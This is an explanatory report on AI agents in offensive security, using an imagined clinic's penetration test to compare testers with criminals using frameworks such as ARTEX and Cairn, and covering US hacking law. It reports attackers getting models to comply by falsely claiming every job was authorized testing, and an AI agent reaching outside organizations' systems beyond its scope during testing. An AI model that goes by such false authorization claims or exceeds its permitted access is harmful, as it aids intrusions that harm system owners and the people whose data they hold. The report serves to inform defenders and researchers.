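# Offensive security research with AI: ethics, law and the release of attack tools

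## What offensive security research is and how AI changed it

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems to find their weaknesses. Researchers look for flaws in software, build tools that find or exploit them, and test networks by trying to break in. The work helps defenders, because an owner who knows about a weakness can fix it, but criminals use the same skills and much of the same software. Until about 2023, a person had to direct nearly every step. Since then, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done a growing share of the work, and by 2026 software built around them could carry out long stretches of an intrusion without human help.

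The running example is an imaginary clinic with a dozen staff, an office network, a database of patient records and a website where patients book appointments and read their letters. A software company wrote the website and sells it to several hundred other clinics. The clinic's manager is worried about ransomware and hires an outside tester.

### What the tester looks for

The tester looks for vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability*, a reference page by CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines one as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Programming errors, configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems cause many of them, and the harm ranges from a brief exposure of private data to physical injury. At the clinic, the tester logs in as an ordinary patient and discovers that the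 site will show her other patients' letters if she requests them by number. This is a vulnerability even though the clinic never wrote down a rule against patients reading each other's letters, because the policy can be implicit.

An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. In this case, it is a short script that requests one letter after another. Knowing about a flaw is different from being able to exploit it, but public accounts often confuse the two. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more careful account, reported by Finley (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that the model had identified certain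 vulnerabilities within hours in an exercise agreed with US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in the same time.

The letter flaw is a zero-day, a flaw in the software company's code that the company doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines a *zero day attack* in its glossary as one that exploits a previously unknown flaw. If a fix is available but the owner hasn't applied it, the flaw is called a one-day, as Happe and Cito (2025) explain in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*. The clinic is responsible for installing the fix for a one-day, while a zero-day needs a fix from the company. Until then, the zero-day exposes every clinic that runs the software, so a tester who finds it for one clinic also learns of a danger to all the others.

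Her engagement is a penetration test, an attempt to break into a system with its owner's agreement to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, describes the method as "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might" and compares it to a health check at the doctor's. The comparison slightly understates the risk. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* warns that a test can damage systems or put them out of action, and that experienced testers can lower this risk but never remove it. The guide therefore emphasizes planning. Before testing starts, the parties set the rules and goals and document management's approval. Discovery and attack follow, with reporting alongside.

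Planning produces an authorization, which is the owner's permission to access or test a system, and a scope, which is the systems, methods and dates that the authorization covers. Testers record the limits in the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints established before the test begins. The clinic's rules might allow work on the booking site and the office network only at night for two weeks in March, and exclude the X-ray machine. A written list can be wrong, so NIST tells testers to verify that every public address on it belongs to the client. The clinic's website may well run on a hosting company's computers, and the clinic cannot give permission on the host's behalf.

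Some owners run a bug bounty instead of signing individual contracts. A bug bounty is a program that pays people who find vulnerabilities and disclose them responsibly. Permission to test comes from the program's published rules, and the owner does not know in advance who will take part.

### Identical keystrokes

A thief could attack the same booking site by logging in as a patient, asking for a letter by number and running the same short script. A log of his session could match the tester's line for line. The same can be true of other penetration tests, which NIST says often involve real attacks on real systems and data.

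The differences between the two people are mostly outside the log. She has the clinic's permission, which he lacks, and she wants the flaw fixed. She opens two or three letters as proof, reports them and deletes her copies, while he takes four thousand and sells them. In practice the sessions diverge at about this point, after both people have read a stranger's medical letter, because a careful tester stops when the next action would cause damage.

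In practice, permission matters more than purpose, because a third party can check permission but has to infer purpose. Permission only helps, however, if someone checks it. In September 2019 police arrested two penetration testers, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, at the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa. The state's court system had hired them to test its digital and physical security, with physical testing authorized at five locations, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). Before the arrest, six officers had told the men they were free to go, according to Diaz's *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026). The men were originally charged with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools, and were not cleared of all criminal charges until early 2020. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged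 With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) attributed the incident to miscommunication between local law enforcement and the court system. In January 2026 the defendants in the men's lawsuit, Dallas County and Chad Leonard, agreed to pay them $600,000. The settlement is not a court finding that the arrest was wrongful, though the clearing of the charges also suggests that it was. To prevent such incidents, NIST's guide recommends that guards know beforehand how to verify that a tester is genuine, through a contact person or a document.

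Hackers call someone a white hat if they work with the system owner's permission or in good faith to improve security, and a black hat if they break in for crime, spying or harm. Including "in good faith" in the first definition is awkward, because someone who means well but has no permission, or goes beyond it, is usually called a grey hat.

Suppose one of the clinic's patients is a programmer. She notices the number on her letter, tries another out of curiosity, sees a stranger's test results and wants to tell somebody. The *Grey Hat Guide* from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes her dilemma. Reporting the flaw reveals that she may have broken the law, but staying silent leaves everyone's letters exposed. Disputes tend to involve grey hats like her because a hired tester can show a contract and a thief doesn't come forward. She provides the evidence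 against herself and has no contract to show, so the dispute is about what her conduct amounted to. The response also depends on who receives the report. In EFF's experience, companies that often deal with vulnerabilities tend to take such reports calmly, while those in other businesses, which would include a clinic, are more likely to panic and call a lawyer.

CERT/CC's *Avoid Risk* gives the standard advice to do research only on equipment one has authorization to use. That works for a program one can install at home, but a booking site runs on other people's machines, so following the advice means asking the owners for permission first.

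A bug bounty program reduces the grey area but does not remove it. In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral, working under Anthropic's bounty program, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The Chinese news site Phoenix gives the fullest details in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), which drew on The Washington Post. The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats. Anthropic confirmed the access but added that Cathedral had first spent days failing to get in through Anthropic's own software. It also accused Cathedral of not fully following the program's rules or disclosing everything it did. Cathedral answered that it had kept data access to the absolute minimum, as good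 practice requires. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another company who reviewed the report for the Post, thought the problem it exposed was real and that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. He may well be right, but that would not settle whether Cathedral had permission for what it did.

### From scanner to agent

Testers have used software for decades. A standard tool, the vulnerability scanner, sends set requests to each machine, compares the replies with the signatures of known vulnerabilities and reports the matches. Two runs against an unchanged system give much the same output. According to NIST, scanners raise many false alarms and miss vulnerabilities that are not in their database. They also rate each weakness by itself, so several low-risk flaws that together would let an attacker in are each rated low. At the clinic, a scanner might well flag an outdated mail server.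 It would probably miss the problem with the letters, because no general database records which patient may read which letter.

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies a written goal, a memory of earlier steps, and tools such as a browser, a command line or the scanner itself. At each step, the model outputs text specifying a tool and how to use it. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or the budget runs out. On the booking site, an agent could log in, notice that letters are numbered, request one with a different number and recognize a stranger's name in the reply, without anyone having written a rule about letters.

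Happe and Cito cite a 2021 survey in which software that could find its own way through an organization's network was not expected in the near future. By July 2023 they had a prototype attacking a single Linux machine, which they had made vulnerable on purpose. In 2024 tool calling, a feature that lets a model invoke functions its user supplies, made such systems much easier to build. Researchers used them to attack websites that year and enterprise networks in 2025. Results were still unreliable. When the researcher Sean Heelan ran one prompt 100 times on part of the Linux kernel's code, using OpenAI's o3 model, eight runs identified a real zero-day. A scanner would be expected to report a flaw either on every run or on none, depending on whether it had the right signature.

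The models then improved sharply. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) report in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that the success rate of cochise, an existing research harness, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with models released from around November 2025. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The same model found bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. In April alone it found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to an internal slide described in a ProPublica story on Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* page.

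Happe and colleagues argue from this history that older tools were limited in what they did, what they could affect and who had the skill to use them, and that agents loosen all three limits at once. They concede that each change has precedents. For example, a network scanner run in a power plant could already have unpredictable effects. They consider the combination new, but this is a conceptual argument that would be hard to confirm by measurement. They also observe that a user can swap the model inside a harness after its release. This point has stronger support, because the cochise figures show how much a swap can improve a harness. A harness that was weak in 2025 may be strong a year later, even if its author changes nothing.

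AI agents also make it harder to keep testing within scope. A scanner works through the addresses its operator enters, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) describes three occasions on which an agent reached the systems of outside organizations. In the summer of 2026, a federal appeals court held that under US hacking law a person, not the agent, does the "accessing", as Mike Masnick explains on Techdirt's *cfaa* page.

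The tester also has to choose between a closed model and an open-weight one. A closed model runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can log her requests, refuse them or close her account. Anthropic controlled Mythos strictly, limiting access to it and giving the general public a restricted version called Fable. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. With enough hardware, users can run it without the maker's supervision, and they can strip out the refusals trained into it. A closed model also raises a privacy issue for the clinic, because any patient letter the agent opens is sent to another company. Until recently, only closed models were strong enough for autonomous testing. Happe and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which small local models achieved competitive results, but these covered only one step of an intrusion, gaining administrator rights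 on a Linux machine.

### Findings, tools and models

All of this is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protection and harm with little or no change. Even research on failure can be dual-use. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which examines why security agents break down on long tasks, confined its experiments to controlled test environments but still acknowledges that understanding the failures could improve offensive agents. The dual-use label applies too widely to settle much, so it helps to ask exactly what a researcher is about to release.

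Offensive security research may produce a finding, which is a fact about a particular flaw, such as the one in the booking software. The tester can report the flaw to the software company, wait for the fix and then publish. Once the clinics have installed the update, the finding and any exploit written for that flaw are of little use to an attacker.

No single patch makes a tool such as her harness obsolete. Happe and colleagues point out that someone who writes an exploit for a specific vulnerability can withhold it until the vendor has patched, but with an agent built to look for any vulnerability, there is no particular vendor to warn. They compare building such an agent to teaching students penetration testing.

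A model is broader still. Most people who use one have no interest in security, and a model can learn to hack without specific training in cybersecurity, as Mythos Preview did. A model's maker normally decides whether to release it, but a researcher who trains a small open-weight model to hack faces the same decision.

Arguments go wrong when they treat these as the same. The old case for publishing vulnerabilities assumes that someone can fix them, so it needs further argument before it can justify releasing a general agent. Likewise, fears about autonomous weapons are a poor reason to object to a paper about a bug that everyone has patched.

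The clinic's tester faces her decisions in roughly this order. Before she touches the booking site, she needs permission from everyone whose machines she will reach. She also needs a model capable of the work, and the maker of a closed model may refuse her or ask who she is. While the agent runs, she must keep it within scope and take responsibility for what it does. Once she finds the letter flaw, she must choose whom to tell and when. If she writes up the work, reviewers will want an account of its risks. Finally, she must decide whether to keep the harness she built to herself, share it with people she has vetted, or put it online for anyone to download.

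## What testers and criminals do with the same models

By the summer of 2026, the clinic's tester could download a free harness instead of building one. These harnesses, called agentic offensive frameworks, let AI agents carry out many or all stages of an intrusion. Attackers could download them too, and much of the recent evidence about AI in real break-ins concerns two of them, ARTEX and Cairn.

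A developer using the name Autumn-27 put ARTEX online in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning dated November 13. The developer said it was for authorized testing within a defined scope. According to the FBI, malicious use had begun by August. The developer took the original down in October, but copies were already circulating. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and types a goal in ordinary language. A group of agents then turns the goal into commands. Attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models.

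Cairn is a more general program. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) of the security company NorForge calls it a problem-solving engine that people also use for penetration testing. The user sets a starting point and a goal. Agents post each fact they discover to a shared board and use the board to choose their next step. A human can also add hints there. In October 2026, Fagerland reported finding more than 20 Cairn control panels that criminals had apparently left open on the internet, where anyone could read their instructions and results. He also found a considerable number of panels that seemed to belong to legitimate testers.

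An intrusion has roughly five stages. The intruder learns about the target, finds a flaw, exploits it, moves further into the network and then does something with the systems or data there.

### Learning about the target

A penetration test starts with finding out what the client owns. A clinic's list of its systems might include the website and the office network but leave out an old login page for the laboratory that runs its blood tests. Looking for missing systems is slow, dull work that an agent can do around the clock.

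Attackers' agents do the same search and benefit in the same way. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding and exploiting systems that get less attention than an organization's main applications, such as supplier portals, staff apps and old services. In Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), Fagerland describes commercially available agents carrying out complex intrusions from start to finish. In one of his cases, described in the full story reprinted as Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), agents found no weakness in a big company's public application and turned to digital records of its other systems. There they found a control panel, and after hours of trial and error they reported getting its server to run their commands. A client might well praise a hired tester for this, provided the panel was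 in scope.

Testers and criminals find their targets differently. The tester has one client, who chose her. The busiest operator that Fagerland watched seems to have fed tasks to his agents automatically. A typical task, written in Chinese, included a list of sites described as real online shops in the US, Canada, Japan and Australia, and as already checked by software to confirm that they accepted orders.

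The length of a prompt is a poor measure of how much AI agents did alone, because people may have gathered information for them beforehand. In November 2026 Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described another group of Chinese-speaking attackers who used Cairn. According to *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026), they often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. But one task came with details someone had gathered in advance, namely the addresses of a supplier's remote-access systems and shared passwords for several of its sites.

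### Finding a flaw

The most impressive results so far are defensive. Mozilla, which had begun searching Firefox's code with AI models, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about twenty times its 2025 average of 21.5 a month. However, many of those bugs might never have been useful to an attacker, and the April total may include a backlog that will not recur.

Mozilla could search its own code, but outside researchers have also found vulnerabilities, using open-weight models. The training company PentesterLab (2026) noted in August that Winfunc had used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, to find six vulnerabilities in NGINX, a widely used web server. One of them let users bypass an access check. The Cairn attackers also used GLM-5.2 in 13 of the 25 operations that Unit 42 attributed to them, and DeepSeek models in the other 12.

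A model's raw output still needs checking. In July, PentesterLab described a team whose bug-hunting agent produced a dashboard of vulnerabilities, most of which did not exist. After the team improved the agent, about 80% of its raw findings were still false. A second agent, used only to disprove the first one's findings, reduced that to around 60%. Getting the agent to log in had also taken up to 80% of the team's model usage.

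*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals, six existing agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten people, while the other agents did worse than most of the people. ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. It raised more false alarms than the human testers and had trouble with programs that require clicking through a graphical interface.

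The study covered one network and ten people, so the exact ranking may be partly luck. The models also date from 2025, so the result probably understates what a good agent could do a year later. The gap between ARTEMIS and the other agents suggests that the harness mattered a great deal then. PentesterLab's account of the NGINX work suggests that this has changed, because Winfunc's earlier versions needed detailed instructions on how to read code and the later ones needed much less guidance. If so, a careful harness gives its owner less of an advantage than it used to, whether the owner is a tester or a criminal.

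Attackers do not usually need new flaws. Unit 42's list for the Cairn operations consists of familiar problems, such as weak passwords, faulty login checks and old public vulnerabilities. It also includes the type of flaw on the clinic's booking site, an insecure direct object reference, which the FBI lists among the ways ARTEX users got in. The tester's agent and a criminal's agent would therefore both be likely to try it.

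### Getting in

Until recently, people expected a human attacker to take over at this point and turn a suspected flaw into a working attack. In September 2026, Google's threat analysts saw the more advanced attackers begin to move from questioning a chatbot to running agents (Google, *ARTEX and Friends*, 2026). By November 16, the analysts had reported what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers using a system called exploit_agent (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). Their findings include a framework that exploited flaws without human input (Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). Those flaws already had patches, so owners who had installed them would have been safe.

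Calling this case the first is debatable, because Fagerland had claimed a month earlier that agents were completing intrusions without human intervention. Whether either case counts as fully automated depends on whether choosing the target is part of the attack.

The best cost figures come from his busiest operator. From September 25 the operator's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and breached those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Claims Journal gives Fagerland's estimate that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of model access, or about $50 per success. That $50 includes the cost of failed attempts. By these numbers, roughly 8% of attempts succeeded, and each attempt cost about $4.

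These numbers are rough. The attempts are counted in sites but the successes in companies, so the success rate per site was higher if some companies had several sites breached. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) also notes that the open panels showed no model usage totals to check the cost against.

The number of breaches is less certain than it looks, because it comes largely from the agents' own records. EconoTimes mentions one claimed intrusion that NorForge confirmed directly. Reuters identified victims from the records and asked them about the breaches, but most did not reply. Deere and the appliance maker SharkNinja acknowledged incidents, two smaller businesses acknowledged being compromised, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating. Agents that hunt for bugs are often wrong about what they have found, though an agent can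 more easily check whether it controls a server than whether a suspected bug is real. Even if half of the claimed breaches were false, the cost per real breach would rise only to about $100.

At $4 an attempt, a criminal has little reason to skip small victims, such as a clinic with a dozen staff. If he were limited by time, he would probably pass over the clinic for a larger victim.

Time did not limit the campaign either, because attacks ran in parallel. Successful intrusions took about 23 hours on average, so 100 of them add up to about 2,300 hours. The campaign had been running for about three weeks, or 500 hours, when Reuters reported on it. On average, four or five of the eventually successful attacks must have been under way at any moment, in addition to all the failed ones.

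The Cairn attackers whom Unit 42 studied had a much better success rate. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September 2026. The attackers gained access or took data at 10 of the organizations, about half. They chose their targets from a much shorter list than the shop raiders did, and when a cheap DeepSeek model failed against one, they tried again with a stronger model. Some operations lasted 20 minutes and others more than 50 hours. The sixfold difference in success rates therefore doesn't show that the spies' agents were six times as good as the thieves' agents.

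For other campaigns, only the number of targets is public. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw one group aim ARTEX at more than 200 organizations in 11 days in October. Another framework, CyberStrikeAI, used 44 agents against targets in Japan, in one of three campaigns covered by *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026). Neither figure measures how many attacks worked.

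The clinic's tester can stop once she has proved the flaw exists. Fagerland's operator wanted lasting access to shops' payment systems, so he had to keep working after his first success.

### Moving further

An attacker who controls one machine usually wants a more powerful account. The FBI, citing another organization's report, warned that some intrusions with ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI gives no average, and the fastest cases may be unusual. At that speed, an attacker who started after a clinic's only technician left for the day could have privileged access before the technician returned.

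In August, Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, said an attacker had used an agentic framework to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in less than 10 hours, which he thought would have taken at least 10 days before AI (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). That is a factor of 24 if he meant days of round-the-clock work, or eight if he meant eight-hour working days.

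Other speed figures are weaker still. SANS, a security training organization, has publicized the claim that AI makes attackers 47 times faster. It compared the 60 to 79 minutes that human intruders take to move from one machine to the next with results from AI research and from tests of NodeZero, a commercial testing agent from Horizon3 that gained full privileges in about 60 seconds. SANS calculated that the machines were 120 to 158 times faster and then halved the result to be conservative, but half of even the lower figure is 60, not 47. The comparison also sets real intrusions by people against tests by machines, and the two did not always do the same task. Agents are surely faster than people at much of this work, but the 47-times figure is too unreliable to use in planning a defense.

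At this stage, NodeZero and ARTEX both try to turn a small foothold into control of the network, NodeZero for paying clients and ARTEX for thieves. A legitimate tester has good reason to attempt this, since scanners miss dangerous combinations of small flaws. Many of the steps would look the same. In one ARTEX case, agents listed which Windows machines lacked a particular security product. The clinic's tester might make the same list and give it to the clinic.

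Ordinary defenses seem to work better against AI-assisted attacks than the headlines suggest. The FBI records attempts to reach the servers that control logins across a network, but security software on the machines blocked them. In early 2026 Amazon investigated a Russian-speaking attacker who used commercial AI tools against firewalls made by Fortinet. He compromised more than 600 organizations in 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, according to TelecomLive's *Amazon says Russian-speaking hacker used AI*. TechRadar's *Russian hacker uses multiple AI tools to break hundreds of firewalls* counts firewalls instead, and one organization can own several. The attacker got in through weak passwords, without using any secret flaws, and gave up on well-secured systems.

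Permission is the clearest boundary between testers and criminals at this stage. ARTEX users who compromised a backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers. The clinic's tester could gain similar access through the computers that host the booking site, because they also serve several hundred other clinics. She doesn't have permission to go on to those clinics, even if it would be easy.

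### Acting on the data

Testers and criminals differ most in what they do after they reach something valuable. Criminals have done things at that point that a well-run penetration test would not include. The Cairn attackers studied by Unit 42 gained access to more than a million member records at an American teachers' union, as well as staff password data. At an industry standards body, they overwrote a live ballot document. In South Korea, criminals used ARTEX to take personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

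Criminals also use models for the business side of their work. Satter, reporting for Reuters, described logs in which a hacker gave terse commands to the AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, and received technical advice. The hacker belonged to Aur0ra, an extortion group that publishes victims' names, typically when they have not paid. The Israeli company Gambit Security linked the use of Cursor to break-ins at seven organizations. A month later it documented a hacking spree that used agents to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) describes a single criminal who used AI to coordinate password theft, plan telephone fraud and extract databases.

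AI does more of the work in some ransomware attacks than in others. *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026), from the threat-intelligence company ZeroFox, examines a toolkit that probably used AI mainly to coordinate work and support experiments. People reviewed the part meant to get past security software. The toolkit's makers had presented it as red-team work, meaning an authorized simulation of an attack. The code apparently did not settle whether this was true, but ZeroFox judged the toolkit criminal because of its links to known ransomware attacks and data theft.

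Criminals can also use what they steal to carry out the next attack. Sabin reports that Amazon found hackers using ARTEX to steal access to AI models, which they then used to look for more credentials. The $50 break-in may cost them nothing, because someone else gets the bill. A legitimate tester has to pay for her own model, and the clinic may have only a few hundred dollars to spend on it.

### How much beginners gain

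The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run sophisticated campaigns. If so, the number of capable attackers could grow quickly, which would matter more than making a few experts faster. The public evidence for this claim is mostly individual cases.

TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* describes a novice who breached 14 organizations with Claude Code and Codex, programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers at OALABS recovered his whole working directory. The agents had surveyed the targets, written the exploits and collected the data. AI had helped him break in but had not helped him avoid getting caught, as the logs revealed who he was and that he was in Addis Ababa. Amazon likewise called the attacker in its firewall case unsophisticated and concluded that commercial AI services can lower the technical barrier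 to attacks.

Neither case is a controlled experiment, so neither can show how much AI helps beginners. A good experiment would recruit beginners, give half of them a model and the other half ordinary search tools and existing hacking software, and compare how the two groups did against the same targets on a closed network. Nobody knows what the man in Addis Ababa would have managed with free scanners and tutorials, or how many other novices tried the same thing and failed. Comparisons of agents with professionals do not measure the help beginners get either, because they test what the agent can do, not how well a beginner can direct it. Still, fourteen breaches from vague prompts are hard to explain unless the agents did most of the hacking.

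Anthropic has more systematic figures on people who misused AI for cyber operations. It scored the actors by risk and found that the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of its study period to 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated operations easier. The figures are consistent with that, but the share could also have risen because skilled criminals adopted AI in greater numbers or because Anthropic got better at catching them. The scores also don't measure how dangerous the actors would have been without AI.

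### The gaps in incident reports

Almost everything known about criminal use comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which security companies and governments describe attacks they have investigated. These reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Fagerland could see his panels because their owners had not protected them, so his sample leans toward careless operators. All of the malicious operators seemed to be after money, and he assumed that state hackers would know how to secure a panel. Unit 42, by contrast, judged with moderate confidence that its Cairn attackers were collecting intelligence for China.

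The sample of known attacks is also uneven because noisy attacks are easier to detect. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. Otto reports that Google similarly sees the automated systems as trading stealth for speed. An attacker who asks a model for advice and types the commands himself leaves much less evidence, and the attack may never appear in a report on AI even if the victim detects it. Porat and Fakterman (2026), in *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure*, describe one espionage campaign that was discovered, in which the attackers used custom malware. There may be many more that were not, but counts of known attacks can't be used to estimate how many.

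The reports also don't show which attacks would have happened without AI. Criminals were exploiting weak passwords and unpatched software long before 2023. In the same week that ARTEX was all over the American media, an unknown group infected about 178 major websites with malware in less than a day through a shared supplier, apparently without AI. Unit 42 judges that autonomous AI increased the volume and coverage of exploitation, but not its complexity. More volume means more victims, but Unit 42's judgment also implies that some of the attacks credited to AI replaced attacks that people would have carried out by hand.

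Most of the investigators also sell protection. On the day Google announced its findings about automated attacks, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presents its AI defense products as the answer. Unit 42's executives told journalists in August that the balance of power had shifted to attackers. Unit 42's analysis of Cairn in November was calmer and recommended patching, better control of accounts and fewer systems facing the internet. The investigators' commercial interest is a reason to trust their descriptions of incidents more than the adjectives they use, but it doesn't make the incidents false. Reuters confirmed some of the Cairn breaches with the victims.

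Several warnings can also rest on one investigation. Many of the figures in the FBI's notice come from reports by others, so finding the three-hour figure in both the notice and a newspaper does not confirm it twice. The notice's count of 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles also calls for caution, because these are copies of a tool on the open internet and their owners may include testers like the clinic's.

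### What is the same and what differs

In the first two stages, listing a target's systems and looking for flaws in them, testers and criminals use agents in nearly identical ways, sometimes with the same model and framework. The techniques for exploiting a flaw and gaining privileges are also often the same. A safeguard that checks only the technique would therefore stop testers about as often as it stops criminals.

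Testers and criminals also make similar claims of permission to their models. The Cairn attackers told their models that every job was authorized security testing and had the framework generate a statement that the client had approved it. Neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused. In the logs that Satter described, the hackers claimed to be running a simulation. The tester would truthfully tell her model much the same thing, and the model cannot independently distinguish her statement from theirs.

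Testers and criminals differ in how many targets they have, who chose those targets and when the work stops. A criminal can aim at 1,200 sites and ignore 1,100 failures. The tester has one client and must report on its whole system, including the parts where her agent found nothing. She also has to remove false alarms before she reports, while a criminal can let his agents try every way in and use whatever works. An agent that is good enough for crime may therefore be too unreliable for honest work. A criminal may also accept being noticed if he can finish before anyone reacts, whereas the tester can warn the clinic in advance and slow her agent down to protect the booking site.

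Well-intentioned testers can still be careless. The apparently legitimate testers on Fagerland's open panels had permission from their clients, but they left their test results where any criminal could read them.

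## Getting legal authority to test a system

Before her agent sends any requests to the booking site, the clinic's tester needs permission that both her client and a court would accept. Hacking laws mostly punish access that the owner did not allow, and few of them excuse good intentions. She can't blame the software either, because a US appeals court has held that the person using an agent is the one who accesses the system. If the agent acts against her instructions, her intent also matters, which is covered in the later section on keeping an agent within scope.

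### What American law prohibits

The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and obtain information from it. It covers practically any machine on the internet. A thief who guesses a clinic employee's password acts without authorization, because he has no right to use the system at all. A patient who logs in with her own password is authorized to use the system, but she may exceed that authorization if she opens a stranger's letter on it.

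The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money, though his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and his corrupt reason for using it did not change that. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either may enter a given part of a computer, such as a file or a folder, or may not.

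In a footnote, however, the Court declined to decide whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can also be a contract or written policy. The law is therefore unclear on the letter flaw, where the site makes patients log in but then gives any logged-in patient whatever letter she requests by number. A defense lawyer would argue that the gate was up, and a prosecutor would answer that everyone knows other people's medical letters are off limits.

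In a similar American case, Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from AT&T in 2010, using a script that submitted one serial number after another to a web page. A jury convicted Auernheimer of conspiring to violate the CFAA and of identity fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, so the court did not decide whether he had lacked authorization. A tester would be unwise to rely on the defense's argument that such access is authorized.

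Prosecutors also have to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorized, according to the Justice Department standard quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). A signed authorization is therefore useful even if it contains a mistake. If the clinic's list includes an address that belongs to the dentist next door, a tester who relied on the list after making reasonable checks has a good defense to a criminal charge. The dentist could still sue her for negligence if she disabled his system.

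Professional testers may face a higher penalty because they work for money. A first offense of obtaining information is normally a misdemeanor, but the maximum rises to five years in prison if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A prosecutor could argue that this higher maximum applies to a hired tester or bounty hunter who knowingly went beyond her permission.

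### The policy against charging good-faith research

In May 2022 the Department of Justice for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. People who look for flaws to extort the owners do not qualify, even if they call it research.

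The Justice Department's policy change was modest. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes it as making an informal position official. But the policy does constrain prosecutors, who must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge and inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead against the specialists' advice. The department also ruled out charges for merely breaking a website's terms of service, for example by using a false name where the site forbids it. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the same applies in most cases where someone only exceeded what a contract allowed.

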